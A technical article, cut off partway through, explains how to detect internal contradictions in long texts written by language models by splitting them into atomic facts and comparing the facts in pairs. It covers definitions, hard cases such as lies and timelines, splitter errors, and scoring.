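# Detecting internal contradictions in long texts written by language models by splitting them into atomic facts

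## What an internal contradiction is

An internal contradiction is two or more statements in one text that cannot all be true of the same situation at the same time. For example, a story may give a character green eyes in the second chapter and brown eyes in the ninth, or a budget's total may not match the items above it. Language models write stories, reports and manuals that run to tens of thousands of words, and some of these texts contain such contradictions. One way to find them is to split the text into atomic facts, which are short, self-contained statements that each carry one piece of information, and check the facts against each other in pairs. This is post-hoc detection, meaning it works on a finished text and does not change how the model writes.

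*Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) includes several short passages from stories that language models wrote. In one, a hospital receptionist looks up a patient's record on her computer and finds the name Michael Johnson, aged 45. She then checks the identification card the patient provided, which shows the name Robert Wilson, also aged 45.

Splitting comes first. A language model with a suitable prompt might turn the passage into seven facts:

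1. The receptionist reviewed the patient's record.
2. The file gives the patient's name as Michael Johnson.
3. The file gives the patient's age as 45.
4. The patient provided an identification card.
5. The receptionist checked the card.
6. The card gives the patient's name as Robert Wilson.
7. The card gives the patient's age as 45.

Seven facts make 7 × 6 / 2 = 21 pairs. A judge, which can be another language model or a smaller classifier, checks whether the two facts in each pair conflict. Facts 3 and 7 agree, and most of the other pairs contain unrelated facts. Facts 2 and 6 look incompatible, so the checker reports them, ideally with the two sentences they came from.

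Strictly speaking, the report is incorrect. A file can show one name and a card another because a clerk opened the wrong record or the patient is carrying someone else's card, and then both facts are true. If the splitter had written "The patient's name is Michael Johnson" and "The patient's name is Robert Wilson", the facts would plainly conflict, but only because the splitter had dropped the words about the file and the card. Li, Guo and colleagues still count the passage as a consistency error, and a reader would probably agree with them if the story never returned to the mismatch. Whether the passage contradicts itself therefore depends on how the facts are worded and what counts as a contradiction.

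### The definition and its hard cases

The definition goes back to Aristotle's law of non-contradiction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contradiction* (2006), the law is that nothing can both hold and not hold of the same thing at the same time and in the same respect. The entry also separates contradictories from contraries. "She is sitting" and "She is not sitting" are contradictories because one must be true and the other false. "The dog is black all over" and "The dog is white all over" are contraries because they cannot both be true but can both be false, for example if the dog is brown. Most slips in a long text are contraries, such as describing the same person's eyes as green and as brown. The definition covers them because it requires only that the statements cannot all be true.

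Two statements in a text can sensibly be called contradictory if they cannot both be true on any interpretation that the text gives a reader some reason to adopt. This is looser than the logician's standard, on which two sentences contradict each other only if no possible world makes both true. *Finding Contradictions in Text* (de Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning, 2008) rejects the logician's standard as too strict to be useful and instead counts sentences as contradictory if they are extremely unlikely to be true together. In its example, one sentence has Sally selling a boat to John and the other has John selling a boat to Sally. Two sales are possible, but a reader who takes both sentences as descriptions of one event will think that somebody has mixed up the names. Fiction needs the looser standard even more. Nolan, in *Impossible Fictions Part I*, describes a film in which a character's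 cigarette is half burned in one shot and barely burned a moment later. A magic cigarette that grows back would make the shots consistent, but nobody watches films that way, and a checker that accepted such explanations would never report anything.

"The door is shut" and "The door is open" conflict only if they concern the same moment, and this condition is the easiest to forget. *CONTRADOC* (Li, Raheja and Kumar, 2023), a dataset of documents with contradictions inserted on purpose, sorts contradictions into eight types. Its example of the causal type is someone who slams a door, after which the door opens. This does not meet the definition of a contradiction, since a door can open after someone slams it. News reports can also appear to conflict because they describe different times, and de Marneffe and colleagues name the rising death toll as a typical source of such apparent conflicts.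 An atomic fact seldom includes the period over which it holds, so a checker for stories has to get that information from somewhere else.

A story's timeline could come from the order of the branches in a hierarchical outline, a tree-shaped plan that breaks each event into smaller ones. For example, "Mara loses the farm" might break down into "Drought ruins the harvest", "The bank refuses a loan" and "Mara sells the land". "The bank refuses a loan" might then break down into "Mara drives to town" and "The manager turns her down". "Mara owns the farm" is true until the sale and "Mara owns no land" is true after it, so a checker that can place the sale in the timeline should not report the pair as a contradiction. An outline can also be checked earlier than the prose because it is written first.

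A character's lie can look like a contradiction even when the text is consistent. Suppose the narrator places Anna at the docks one night, and she later tells the police that she spent that night at home. It is true in the story both that she was at the docks and that she told the police otherwise. De Marneffe and colleagues deliberately counted conflicting reports as contradictions in their own task. For example, they marked two reports about Jean Charles de Menezes at Stockwell station as contradictory because eyewitnesses in one said he jumped over the turnstile, while leaked documents in the other suggested he walked in casually. This policy suits an analyst who compares reports to find discrepancies, but in a detective novel it would flag every lie. Automatic judges can apply the same policy unintentionally. *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information*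 (2026) found that a model that scores whether a text supports a statement often gave high scores to statements that people had labelled wrong, and that it repeatedly mistook speech and accusations for facts.

An unreliable narrator may lie throughout a text. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"*, discusses a song whose singer plays Ugly Dave, an old, one-eyed stockman who boasts of his riding, branding and shearing and finally claims to be duke of everything. Lewis argues that what is true in this fiction is that a stockman tells a boastful pack of lies. It follows that Dave's claims are not facts of the story, and a conflict among them would be a conflict within his boasting. No line of the song states that he is lying. Listeners infer it from how extreme the boasts become, so a list of atomic facts taken from the song one by one would not capture it.

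Some contradictions are intentional. Nolan's example is Graham Priest's story *Sylvan's Box*, in which the characters find a box that is completely empty and also contains a statue. The story depends on this contradiction, so it is not a mistake, although a checker would be correct to report it as an internal contradiction.

Rounding is a simpler case. "About 50 people" and "48 people" do not conflict, because a rounded number stands for a range. De Marneffe and colleagues' system represents numbers as ranges, so it does not count "over 100" and "200" as a mismatch. Li, Raheja and Kumar give an example of a numeric contradiction that rounding cannot explain, in which all the kidney donors are between 20 and 45 years old, but Lisa, who donates her kidney, is 70.

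Suppose a family saga has a grandfather and a grandson who are both called Henry. "Henry died in 1911" and "Henry enlisted in 1940" are both true, of different men, and a splitter that keeps the name but does not record which Henry is meant will produce a false alarm. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the general problem with two sentences, one saying that a boat sank in the Pacific Ocean and the other that a boat sank in the Atlantic. The sentences conflict only if they are about the same boat. No fixed rule about identity gets this right. If a judge never assumes that two sentences describe the same event, it will find contradictions only between sweeping universal claims. If it always assumes they do, a report that Ruth Bader Ginsburg joined the Supreme Court contradicts a report that someone had a sandwich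 for lunch. Within a single text, the surrounding sentences usually make clear who is who, which is a good reason for a splitter to include that information in each fact.

The last hard case is a conflict that only world knowledge reveals. In another passage in *Lost in Stories*, a Lady Emily takes out her iPhone in nineteenth-century London. Neither "The story takes place in Victorian London" nor "Emily owns an iPhone" is absurd alone, and no word in one negates a word in the other, so the reader has to know when iPhones appeared to see the conflict. This is still an internal contradiction, because given that knowledge, two statements in the text conflict. It would stop being one if the story revealed that Emily was a time traveller. Such cases made up 27.5% of the contradictions in one of the test sets that de Marneffe and colleagues annotated, and 13.0% of the 131 contradictory pairs that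 they collected from news, Wikipedia and similar sources.

Researchers do not all define internal contradictions the same way. The scheme of Li, Guo and colleagues has 19 subtypes of consistency error, including abandoned plot elements, shifts of style and inconsistencies of tone. An abandoned plot element is a flaw, but it does not require two statements that cannot both be true. Readers therefore need to check what each study counted before comparing error counts.

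### How a judge labels a pair and how to score it

Pair judges build on natural language inference (NLI), the task of labelling a pair of statements as entailment, neutral or contradiction. The first statement is the premise and the second is the hypothesis. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) defines the labels for its raters by what follows if the premise is true. The hypothesis must then be true under entailment, must be false under contradiction, and may be either under neutral. Bowman and colleagues gave their crowdworkers the caption "Two dogs are running through a field." This caption entails that there are animals outdoors, is neutral on whether some puppies are running to catch a stick, and contradicts the statement that the pets are sitting on a couch.

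People agree on these labels fairly well, though far from perfectly. Bowman and colleagues collected five labels for each of about 57,000 pairs, and all five matched in 58.3% of cases. Agreement beyond chance was highest for contradiction (0.77, where 1 is perfect) and lowest for neutral (0.60). *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* (2026) reports that on Hebrew data, contradiction was the hardest label for every judge, human or model. Agreement on it ranged from 0.457 for the model gpt-5.4-mini to 0.812 for the better of two human annotators. The difference probably comes from how the contradictions were made. Bowman's crowdworkers were free to invent a false caption, which made the contradictions easy to spot, while the Hebrew dataset used small edits, such as a swapped name, a changed number or an antonym. Errors in long generated texts probably look more like these small edits,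 so high scores on the older English data may overstate how well a judge would detect them.

Three numbers describe how well a checker does. Precision is the share of flagged items that are real, and recall is the share of real items that the checker flags. Suppose a novel contains 10 real contradictions, and a checker flags 20 pairs, of which 8 are real. Precision is 8/20, or 40%, and recall is 8/10, or 80%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

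F1 = 2 × 0.40 × 0.80 / (0.40 + 0.80) ≈ 0.53

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which lies closer to the lower of the two than the ordinary average does. A checker therefore cannot get a good F1 by flagging everything or by flagging only one obvious case. The 2008 system of de Marneffe and colleagues reached 61.9% precision and 31.7% recall on one development set, for an F1 of about 42%. It discarded text pairs that did not describe the same event. Without this filter, precision was 55.1% and recall was almost unchanged.

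Recall is harder to measure than precision, which can be measured by reading the flagged pairs. Measuring recall requires knowing every contradiction in the text, which is close to impossible for a novel. This is why many tests use planted contradictions, which researchers insert into a text.

### Errors that resemble it

A factual error is a conflict between a text and the world, so a single statement is enough to produce one. "Paris is the capital of Spain" is wrong regardless of the sentences around it. We use world knowledge to refute this statement, whereas in the case of Emily's iPhone we use it to link two statements in the text.

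Disagreement with a source document is a separate problem, and the usual concern with summaries and answers based on retrieved documents. *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* (2021), which presents an early scheme for annotating machine-written text, labels the two differently. Given a headline about record economic growth in China, a model wrote that the Chinese economy had fallen 10% that month. This is labeled "Off-Prompt" because it conflicts with the prompt. A passage saying that Mall of America plans to furlough hundreds of employees and has no plans to restrict their hours is labeled "Self-Contradiction" because the model wrote both conflicting claims.

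Internal contradiction is most often confused with contradiction between separately sampled answers, because researchers often call that self-contradiction too. Mündler and colleagues (2023), who used the term this way, had the model write a second sentence for the same context as each sentence of a generated text, under constraints that kept the two comparable. A language model then compared the two sentences, and if they conflicted, a further step removed the conflicting information from the text. With the ChatGPT of the time, 17.7% of sentences showed such a conflict, and detection reached an F1 of about 80%. Text available online could not settle 35.2% of the contradictions. This is a strong advantage of the method, since looking things up would not have caught them.

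These figures measure conflicts between a sentence in the text and a resampled sentence that was never part of it, not conflicts inside one text. A biography could have a conflict of this kind at every sixth sentence and still be consistent with itself. Resampling can also miss real contradictions. If a model always gives the heroine green eyes in chapter two and brown eyes in chapter nine, resampling those sentences finds no conflict, even though the book contradicts itself.

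Later work has mostly refined the unit of comparison. *FactSelfCheck* (Sawczyn, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) reduces an answer to triples such as (Robert Smith, member of, The Cure), samples further answers to the same question, and in the simplest version scores each triple by the share of samples that lack it. Giving a model a list of suspect facts to correct raised factual content by 35% over the baseline, compared with 8% when the list held whole suspect sentences. One of the detectors in *HalluScan* (2026) splits five sampled answers into atomic claims and, for each pair of answers, divides the number of shared claims by the number of distinct claims in the two together. Two answers with ten claims each, six of them shared, score 6/14, or about 0.43. The score can be low without any contradiction, because two correct answers may mention different things.

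Fan, Duan and Xu (2026), in *IUQ*, point out a weakness of this whole family of methods. Long answers may differ from sample to sample, but they seldom contradict themselves, because a model chooses each new word based on everything it has already written. In their example, a model gets a historical figure's profession wrong and then invents a full biography to match. Further samples are much the same. The answers start to vary only when the researchers ask about the profession alone, in a new session. Their method therefore turns each claim into separate questions and compares the replies with the original text.

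### Consistency and truth

If two claims about the world cannot both be true, at least one is false. A confirmed contradiction in a report is therefore useful because it proves there is an error without the need to consult another source. It does not show which claim is wrong, and if the claims are contraries, both may be. For example, if a report gives a bridge's opening year as 1931 on one page and 1934 on another, the bridge may have opened in 1932.

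A consistent text can still be false throughout, as the invented biography was. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) give a medical example in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, where two versions of the language model Llama 3 made the same mistake on a multiple-choice question about a pregnant patient. When the researchers shuffled the answer options, one version changed its answer, while the other kept choosing tetracycline, a drug with known risks in pregnancy. A consistency check would catch the first version's mistake but miss the second's, which is arguably more dangerous. The researchers conclude that current detection techniques track consistency, not correctness. Their evidence comes from multiple-choice tests, but *A statistical measure of trust in generative AI* (2026) also notes that sampling methods in general may miss a falsehood that every sample repeats.

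The standard example of a contradiction in fiction is Dr Watson's war wound, which *A Study in Scarlet* places in his shoulder and *The Sign of Four* apparently places in his leg. Nolan remarks that when two Wikipedia articles disagree, at least one is wrong about the facts, but there seem to be no facts behind Conan Doyle's stories that could settle the question. (He adds that the example is imperfect because Watson might have had two wounds.) A story's own facts can then be checked only for consistency with each other. A checker can report that the two locations conflict, but the choice between them is up to the author.

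Lewis divides an inconsistent story into consistent fragments and counts as true whatever is true in at least one fragment. It is then true that Watson's wound was in his shoulder and true that it was in his leg, but not true that it was in both, because he had only one wound. This account suits a list of atomic facts rather well, because each entry can be true even when the entries can't be true together. In classical logic a contradiction implies every statement, so a checker that drew conclusions freely from the full list could "prove" anything about Watson. Comparing the entries with each other avoids that.

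Splitting a text and comparing the pieces in pairs is a reliable way to find internal contradictions only if four assumptions hold:

1. Splitting preserves what the text states, including who said it, when it held and whom it concerns.
2. Every contradiction shows up between two atomic facts, so that none needs three or more to appear.
3. The judge is accurate enough for the number of pairs it has to read, which grows roughly with the square of the number of facts.
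4. The checker can tell facts that rightly change in the course of the text from facts that conflict.

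## Splitting a text into atomic facts

The atomic fact comes from work on a different problem, measuring how much of a generated text is true, although researchers had graded summaries with similar units since 2004. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) compared biographies of 183 people, written by three commercial systems, with Wikipedia. It split each biography into atomic facts because even single sentences were too coarse to label true or false. In ChatGPT's biographies, 40% of sentences mixed information that Wikipedia supports with information that it does not. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, drafted the facts and human annotators revised them. A biography by ChatGPT contained about 35 facts, or 4.4 per sentence.

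The score of a text is then a simple share:

FActScore = facts that the source supports / all facts in the text

ChatGPT averaged 58.3%. The score assumes, among other things, that the source does not contradict itself. Wikipedia mostly meets this condition, although Min and colleagues found an article that credited a director with one award for the film *Kick* in a table and several in the prose. We cannot assume this when searching for internal contradictions, because we are checking the text against itself to find out whether it is consistent.

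Splitting mistakes also do more damage in a pairwise check than in a comparison with Wikipedia. A badly worded fact gets one wrong label when it is compared with Wikipedia, but when the 35 facts of a biography are compared with each other, it takes part in 34 comparisons and can cause an error in each. Missing context is also harder to recover. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives the example of a claim that "the court" helped secure Bush's presidency by halting the Florida recount. A web search will identify that court. But if a novel has two courts, a pair judge given two facts about "the court" cannot look up which court each fact means.

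### One paragraph, step by step

Suppose a model has written this paragraph for a local history:

> Edith Vance opened the Harrow ferry in May 1931. It ran every day unless the river rose above four metres, and it closed only once, in March 1947. Her brother Tom told the local paper that the ferry had never been late. Vance died in 1940, and Tom took over. During the 1947 closure, she carried the mail across in a rowing boat.

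The splitter first extracts the separate statements. The third sentence contains two, that Tom is her brother and that he told the paper something. The last sentence also contains two, that there was a closure in 1947 and that she carried the mail during it.

Next it replaces pronouns with names, so "it" becomes "the Harrow ferry" and "she" becomes "Edith Vance". *FactReasoner* (Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025), a system that checks long answers against outside passages, uses two prompts for this. The first splits the text and asks for nouns in place of pronouns, and the second replaces any pronouns that remain. Both prompts forbid adding information. "Tom" therefore does not become "Tom Vance", because the paragraph never gives his surname and Edith may have married.

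Dates and conditions have to stay with the statements they limit. In a worked example from the FactReasoner prompt, the model should extract from a paragraph about Lula the fact that he has been Brazil's 39th president since 2023 and the fact that he was its 35th from 2003 to 2010. Without the dates, these would appear to contradict each other. In the ferry paragraph, "unless the river rose above four metres" belongs with "ran every day", and the fact about the mail needs the date of the closure.

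Finally, the splitter removes duplicates. "There was a closure in 1947" adds nothing to the statement that the ferry closed only once, in March 1947, so it can go. This leaves eight facts:

1. Edith Vance opened the Harrow ferry in May 1931.
2. The Harrow ferry ran every day unless the river rose above four metres.
3. The Harrow ferry closed only once, in March 1947.
4. Tom is Edith Vance's brother.
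5. Tom told the local paper that the Harrow ferry had never been late.
6. Edith Vance died in 1940.
7. Tom took over the Harrow ferry after Edith Vance died.
8. Edith Vance carried the mail across the river in a rowing boat in March 1947.

Facts 6 and 8 conflict, and a pair judge can see this without reading the paragraph.

Removing near-duplicate facts can hide contradictions, because two conflicting facts are often near-duplicates. For example, "The ferry opened in 1931" and "The ferry opened in 1934" differ by one digit. *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark for checking the claims in peer reviews, removes both exact duplicates and near-duplicates, which makes sense if the aim is a tidy set of claims. When the aim is to find contradictions, a splitter should drop a fact only if another fact implies it.

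Some evidence supports doing the steps separately and on small pieces of text. *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) found that models produced noticeably better facts when they worked sentence by sentence than when they split a whole response at once. With Gemini-3-Pro, making each sentence self-contained added 2 points of F1. Doing this in a separate stage before splitting was 3 points better than doing both in one pass.

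### Why the splitter must not correct the text

In the FactReasoner prompt, Marinescu and colleagues include the rule "Atomic statements may contradict one another." They also tell the model that the paragraph may contain false information, that it must not alter this information, and that it should reuse the paragraph's own words where possible. They need these rules because if the model corrected an error while splitting the text, their fact-checker would never receive the error. The rules matter even more when searching for internal contradictions.

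A language model given the earlier statement that Vance died in 1940 may well treat "she" in the last sentence as a mistake and write "Tom carried the mail across the river in March 1947." The facts on the list then all agree, so the checker reports nothing and nobody who reads the list can tell that anything was wrong. A false alarm is much less harmful, since an editor can look up the two sentences and dismiss it.

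*Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) reports a splitter making this kind of correction. The input claimed that Ferdinand Marcos and José Rizal had founded the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, and the splitter returned four facts, each denying that one of the men had founded one of the institutions. The correction would hide a contradiction if the same text later named the real founders, and would create one if the text repeated the claim about Marcos and the splitter left it unchanged the second time. *AtomEval* (2026), a method for evaluating reworded claims, does not allow such corrections, because it requires a valid rewording of a false claim to keep the false proposition.

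Instructions alone will not stop every correction. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) recommends a filter that discards any fact that the original claim does not support. The filter should catch the fact about Tom and the mail, because the original sentence has "she". It has to compare each fact only with its own sentence and enough context to resolve the pronouns. If it used the whole paragraph, it might discard the correct fact about Edith because she was dead. After the filter discards a bad fact, the splitter has to process the sentence again to recover the correct fact.

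### What splitting loses

Splitting a text can also change its meaning without correcting it. Most of these changes are smaller, such as a missing word or a wrong name, and their effect depends mainly on whether the extracted fact is weaker or stronger than the original statement.

A fact is weaker than the original if the original implies it but not the other way round. Anything that conflicts with the weaker fact also conflicts with the original, so weakening can hide a real conflict but cannot create a false one. A stronger fact keeps every real conflict and may add false ones. If neither implies the other, as when the splitter names the wrong person, both errors are possible.

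Dropping a condition makes a fact stronger, which can create a false conflict. "The Harrow ferry ran every day" conflicts with the closure in 1947, although the original paragraph is consistent. *MedRAGChecker* (2026), which checks medical answers, splits them into triples of subject, relation and object, and its prompt puts conditions and doubts into the relation. For example, a drug "reduces X when" the patient takes it with food, or "may cause" a side effect. Dropping a cause makes a fact weaker, which can hide a real conflict. According to the text in an example from Hu and colleagues, France cancelled the visas of 183 Pakistani citizens because Imran Khan criticised President Macron, but the splitter keeps the cancellations and drops the reason. If a later page gave forged papers as the reason, the checker would miss the conflict.

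Removing an attribution changes what a fact claims, just as removing a condition does. Without "Tom told the local paper", fact 5 becomes "The Harrow ferry had never been late", which conflicts with any later mention of a late crossing, even if the author meant to show Tom boasting. The prompt of *TriQua* (2026), a method for evaluating factuality, treats the existence of an opinion as the fact, so "Critics described the movie as thrilling" becomes "Critics expressed a positive view." This version keeps the attribution but omits the specific opinion, so it would not conflict with a later chapter saying that the same critics had admired the film but found it slow.

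Even a correctly worded attribution can mislead the judge. The FactReasoner prompt for judging pairs includes a paragraph with an estimate that the Amazon produces around 20 percent of the world's oxygen, followed by a sentence beginning with "However" that puts its contribution near zero. The prompt labels the pair a contradiction, so the judge learns to flag a passage that most readers would take as reporting a popular estimate and then correcting it.

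The difficulty with negation is often in telling how much of the sentence the "not" covers. "The council did not close the ferry because of the flood" can mean that the council closed it for some other reason. A splitter that shortens this to "The council did not close the ferry" makes the statement stronger and creates a false conflict with the closure in fact 3.

Dropping a word like "only" or "most" can hide a real contradiction or create a false one. Without "only once", fact 3 becomes "The Harrow ferry closed in March 1947", which is compatible with another closure in 1952. If "Most passengers were farmers" loses "most", it falsely conflicts with a passage about a doctor who took the ferry every week. AtomEval stores such words in a separate slot next to the subject, relation and object. The slot holds anything that changes the conditions under which a statement is true, including negation,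 time, place, quantity, comparison, order and words like "only". This list is a good checklist for any splitter.

Replacing a pronoun with the wrong name can create a false contradiction or hide a real one. Suppose the history also contains the sentences "Tom married Ruth in 1938. She had never learned to row." If the splitter takes "she" to be Edith, the new fact falsely conflicts with Edith's trip in the rowing boat. If it takes the "she" in the boat to be Ruth, the real contradiction about Edith's death disappears, and a false one about Ruth's rowing replaces it. Prompt writers make this kind of mistake too. In a worked example in the FactReasoner prompt for replacing pronouns, the novel in the context is *The Edge of Something*, but the sample answer replaces "it" with *The Edge of Tomorrow*. A splitter that made the same mistake would produce facts with two different titles for the author's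 latest book.

A less obvious problem arises when the facts use two names for the same person. Another example in the FactReasoner prompts has one fact about the birth of Glenn Allen Anzalone and several about Glenn Danzig, his stage name. If the text later gave Danzig a different birthday, a judge that saw only the two birthday facts would miss the conflict, because neither fact shows that both names belong to one man. The splitter can prevent this by using one name throughout.

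Some sentences can be read in more than one way. In Metropolitansky and Larson's example, AI has advanced energy and agriculture "at Company A and Company B", which may mean both fields at both companies or one field at each. Their splitter, Claimify, tries to resolve the ambiguity from context and discards the whole sentence if it can't, even if parts of it are clear. This prevents false contradictions caused by misreading the sentence, but real contradictions involving it may be missed.

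The last kind of loss comes from facts that are too coarse, which tend to hide conflicts. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that when one claim contained several statements, the checking model often accepted the whole claim on evidence for part of it. A judge could similarly overlook the rowing boat at the end of a long sentence about Edith's career.

Splitting a text too finely can hide real contradictions or create false ones. In an example from Hu and colleagues, the splitter extracted "Other countries have proved something" from a claim that other countries had proved the US drug regulator wrong about hydroxychloroquine. Nothing in the text could conflict with that fact. In another of their examples, the splitter turned the statement that North America, Europe and Asia surround the Arctic Ocean into three facts, one for each continent. A judge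 that read them literally would find that they conflict, since an ocean surrounded by Europe could not also border Asia. Splitting also has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that a claim that California banned plastic bags could be split further, down to "California exists."

### How much depends on the splitter

Different splitters produce very different lists from the same text. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) cites a comparison in which the average number of facts per biography ranged from 20.2 to 32.9. The gap was wider for the longer Bing Chat answers that Hu and colleagues used, where the FActScore prompt gave 57.6 facts per answer and the Wice prompt gave 18.3.

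Metropolitansky and Larson also compared the quality of the lists. They ran four splitters, all using GPT-4o, on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot. They then used a language model to judge whether each claim followed from its source sentence and context, and how many of the sentence's verifiable details the claims covered. Its judgments of whether a claim followed differed from the researchers' own labels in 5 of 80 cases.

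| Splitter | Claims | Claims that follow from the source | Verifiable details covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% |
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% |

For our purposes, the third column is about false conflicts and the fourth about hidden ones. DnD produced roughly 3,000 claims that did not follow from the source, compared with about 120 for Claimify, and each of them could set off false alarms. VeriScore rarely invents anything but misses 44% of the details. This is worse than it sounds, because a contradiction has two sides and both have to survive. If the losses are independent, both sides survive with probability 0.561², or about 31%, for VeriScore. The figure is about 77% for Claimify and 85% for DnD. (Independence is a rough assumption, and all of this ignores details that no outside source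 could verify, which in a novel is nearly everything.)

The third column is also somewhat too favorable. Metropolitansky and Larson discuss a sentence in which John Smith supports government regulations during a podcast on electric vehicles. The shorter claim "John Smith supports government regulations" seems to follow from it, but would produce a false conflict if Smith opposed regulating AI in another chapter.

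The quality of the split also depends on the model. In Peerify, the small model Qwen3-4B reached an F1 of 0.707, compared with 0.895 for o4-mini and 0.915 for GPT-5-mini. Most of the gap was in recall, so the small model mainly left claims out.

In fact-checking, splitting has had mixed effects on the accuracy of the final verdict. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced a small fact-checking model of the same name, reported almost no change for GPT-4 and no consistent gain for specialised models, at two to four times the cost. Hu and colleagues later tested three splitters with three checking models on four datasets. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on supported and unsupported claims, on which guessing scores 50%. On claims from Wikipedia, splitting with the FActScore prompt raised a weak checker, AlignScore, from 54.8% to 56.9% but lowered the much stronger MiniCheck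 from 80.0% to 71.1%. On ChatGPT answers, the same prompt lowered GPT-4o-mini from 65.3% to 57.9%, whereas the VeriScore prompt, which produced fewer facts, raised it to 67.3%.

Hu and colleagues explain this as a trade-off:

gain = A(k_d) × (1 − E) − A(k_o) × (1 − e)

Here A(k) is the checker's accuracy on an input of complexity k, k_o is the complexity of the original text, and k_d is the complexity of the pieces. E is the combined error from splitting the text and searching for evidence for every piece, and e is the error from a single search for the original. Simpler inputs make a weak checker much more accurate but help a strong one only a little, and the strong one is still affected by the errors from splitting and searching.

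One test of splitting used 3,000 inputs, each made of one to nine single-sentence claims. For inputs with nine claims, F1 was 0.62 without splitting, rose to 0.73 with six pieces and fell back to 0.62 with nine. For inputs with one claim, F1 fell from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine pieces.

Later results fit this pattern. *CREDENCE* (2026) reports a gain of 25.8 points from splitting complex scientific claims, but only 0.2 points for claims that were already atomic. It attributes this to the way strong evidence for two parts of a claim can hide a contradiction in the third. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting raised F1 by 0.0625 on one dataset when every piece had its own evidence, but noisy pieces without their own evidence lowered it by 0.0672 on another. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that splitting numerical claims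 into sub-questions made the verdicts worse, mainly because some sub-questions led the model away from the central point.

All of these studies compared facts with outside evidence, so they are only a rough guide to detecting internal contradictions. A pairwise check needs no search, which removes one source of error from E. It also compares two small statements directly, and splitting seems to help most with such comparisons. But each splitting error carries over into many pairs. I expect splitting to help more with a long novel than with a short answer, but these experiments do not establish this.

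### Adding just enough context

Adding some context back to each fact can restore the meaning lost in splitting. Gunjal and Durrett argue that fully atomic facts are the wrong unit and propose "molecular" facts, which include just enough context to have only one reading on their own. For example, if a swimmer and a footballer are both named Dick Hanley, a fact about the swimmer should refer to him as "Dick Hanley, the swimmer". When several descriptions would work, Gunjal and Durrett prefer the one that the most documents would support, so a profession is usually better than a date of birth.

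They tested this on 726 claims from biographies of people who share a name. Bare atomic facts led to the right verdict, based on the right person's page, in 68.7% of cases. Three ways of adding context raised this to between 73.4% and 76.2%. A simple prompt scored highest, but it doubled the length of the facts, and in a sample of 25, people judged that 56% contained more than they needed. Molecular facts scored 74.7%, and the share containing more than they needed was 24%.

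Adding too much context also causes errors. In a separate experiment, Gunjal and Durrett found that between 1.7% and 9.6% of rewritten claims contained an unnecessary detail that could make an otherwise supported claim fail. If the splitter identified Edith throughout the ferry paragraph as "Edith Vance, who died in 1940", a pairwise check would also find a conflict between "Edith Vance, who died in 1940, opened the Harrow ferry in May 1931" and her trip in the rowing boat. The check would then report one contradiction several times, and most of the reports would point to the wrong sentence.

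The added context should also come from the text itself. Gunjal and Durrett's method prompts a model to judge from memory whether several people share a name, and Metropolitansky and Larson object that relying on the model's memory can introduce errors. In fiction, such an error could give a character the biography of a real person with the same name. Claimify puts inferred words in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". A checker could treat a conflict as less certain when it depends on bracketed words.

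Another option is to keep the facts short and show the judge the surrounding text. The FactReasoner prompt for judging pairs includes the paragraph along with the two statements, though facts from distant chapters would need two passages. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) similarly checked each atomic fact a second time with the full claim as context, and some scores rose while others fell.

The model that splits a text can also correct its own list of facts. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4o look for splitting errors and rewrite the list, which raised balanced accuracy with the FActScore prompt from 57.9% to 67.0% on the ChatGPT answers. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) instead splits the text to the level of detail that the checking model handles best.

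Some facts depend on each other, and adding a few words of context to each is not enough. *MedSNIP* (2026) groups such facts into "snippets" and compares the snippets with atomic facts written by experts, using 276 medical entries. With GPT-5.4 as the checker, snippets from every splitter scored higher than the expert facts, by 0.045 when the small model Llama-3.1-8B did the splitting and by 0.099 when GPT-5.4 did. Adding context alone achieved 94% of the gain where the facts could stay atomic, but only 26% where they had to be merged. Average F1 varied much less across splitters (0.019) than across checkers (0.113).

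## Comparing the facts in pairs

A pairwise check turns a list of facts into a list of suspected contradictions in six steps:

1. Number the facts from 1 to n and record the sentence each one came from.
2. Form every pair. Each fact has n − 1 partners, and adding these up counts each pair twice, so there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs.
3. Discard pairs of facts that have nothing to do with each other.
4. Give each remaining pair to a judge, which scores how likely the two facts are to conflict.
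5. Flag the pairs that score above a chosen threshold.
6. Report each flagged pair with its source sentences, so that an editor can look them up.

The eight facts about the Harrow ferry make only 28 pairs, but 200 facts make 19,900 and 2,000 make almost 2 million. At 4.4 facts per sentence, the rate Min and colleagues found in ChatGPT's biographies, a novel of 5,000 sentences would have 22,000 facts and about 242 million pairs. A checker can therefore skip the third step for a short answer, but not for a novel.

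A model's judgement of whether two facts contradict each other often depends on their order, though it should not, because if A contradicts B then B contradicts A. *ECon* (2024) tested several kinds of model at detecting conflicts between two texts and found that most of their predictions were sensitive to the order. Scoring each pair in both orders guards against this but doubles the number of comparisons.

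### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that 200 facts contain 5 real conflicts, which leaves 19,895 compatible pairs. A judge that finds 4 of the 5 conflicts and wrongly flags 1% of the compatible pairs raises 4 correct alarms and about 199 false ones. Precision is 4/203, or about 2%, so an editor has to look up about 50 pairs for every real conflict. In general,

precision = r × c / (r × c + f × (N − c))

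where N is the number of pairs, c the number of real conflicts, r the judge's recall and f its false-alarm rate, the share of compatible pairs that it flags.

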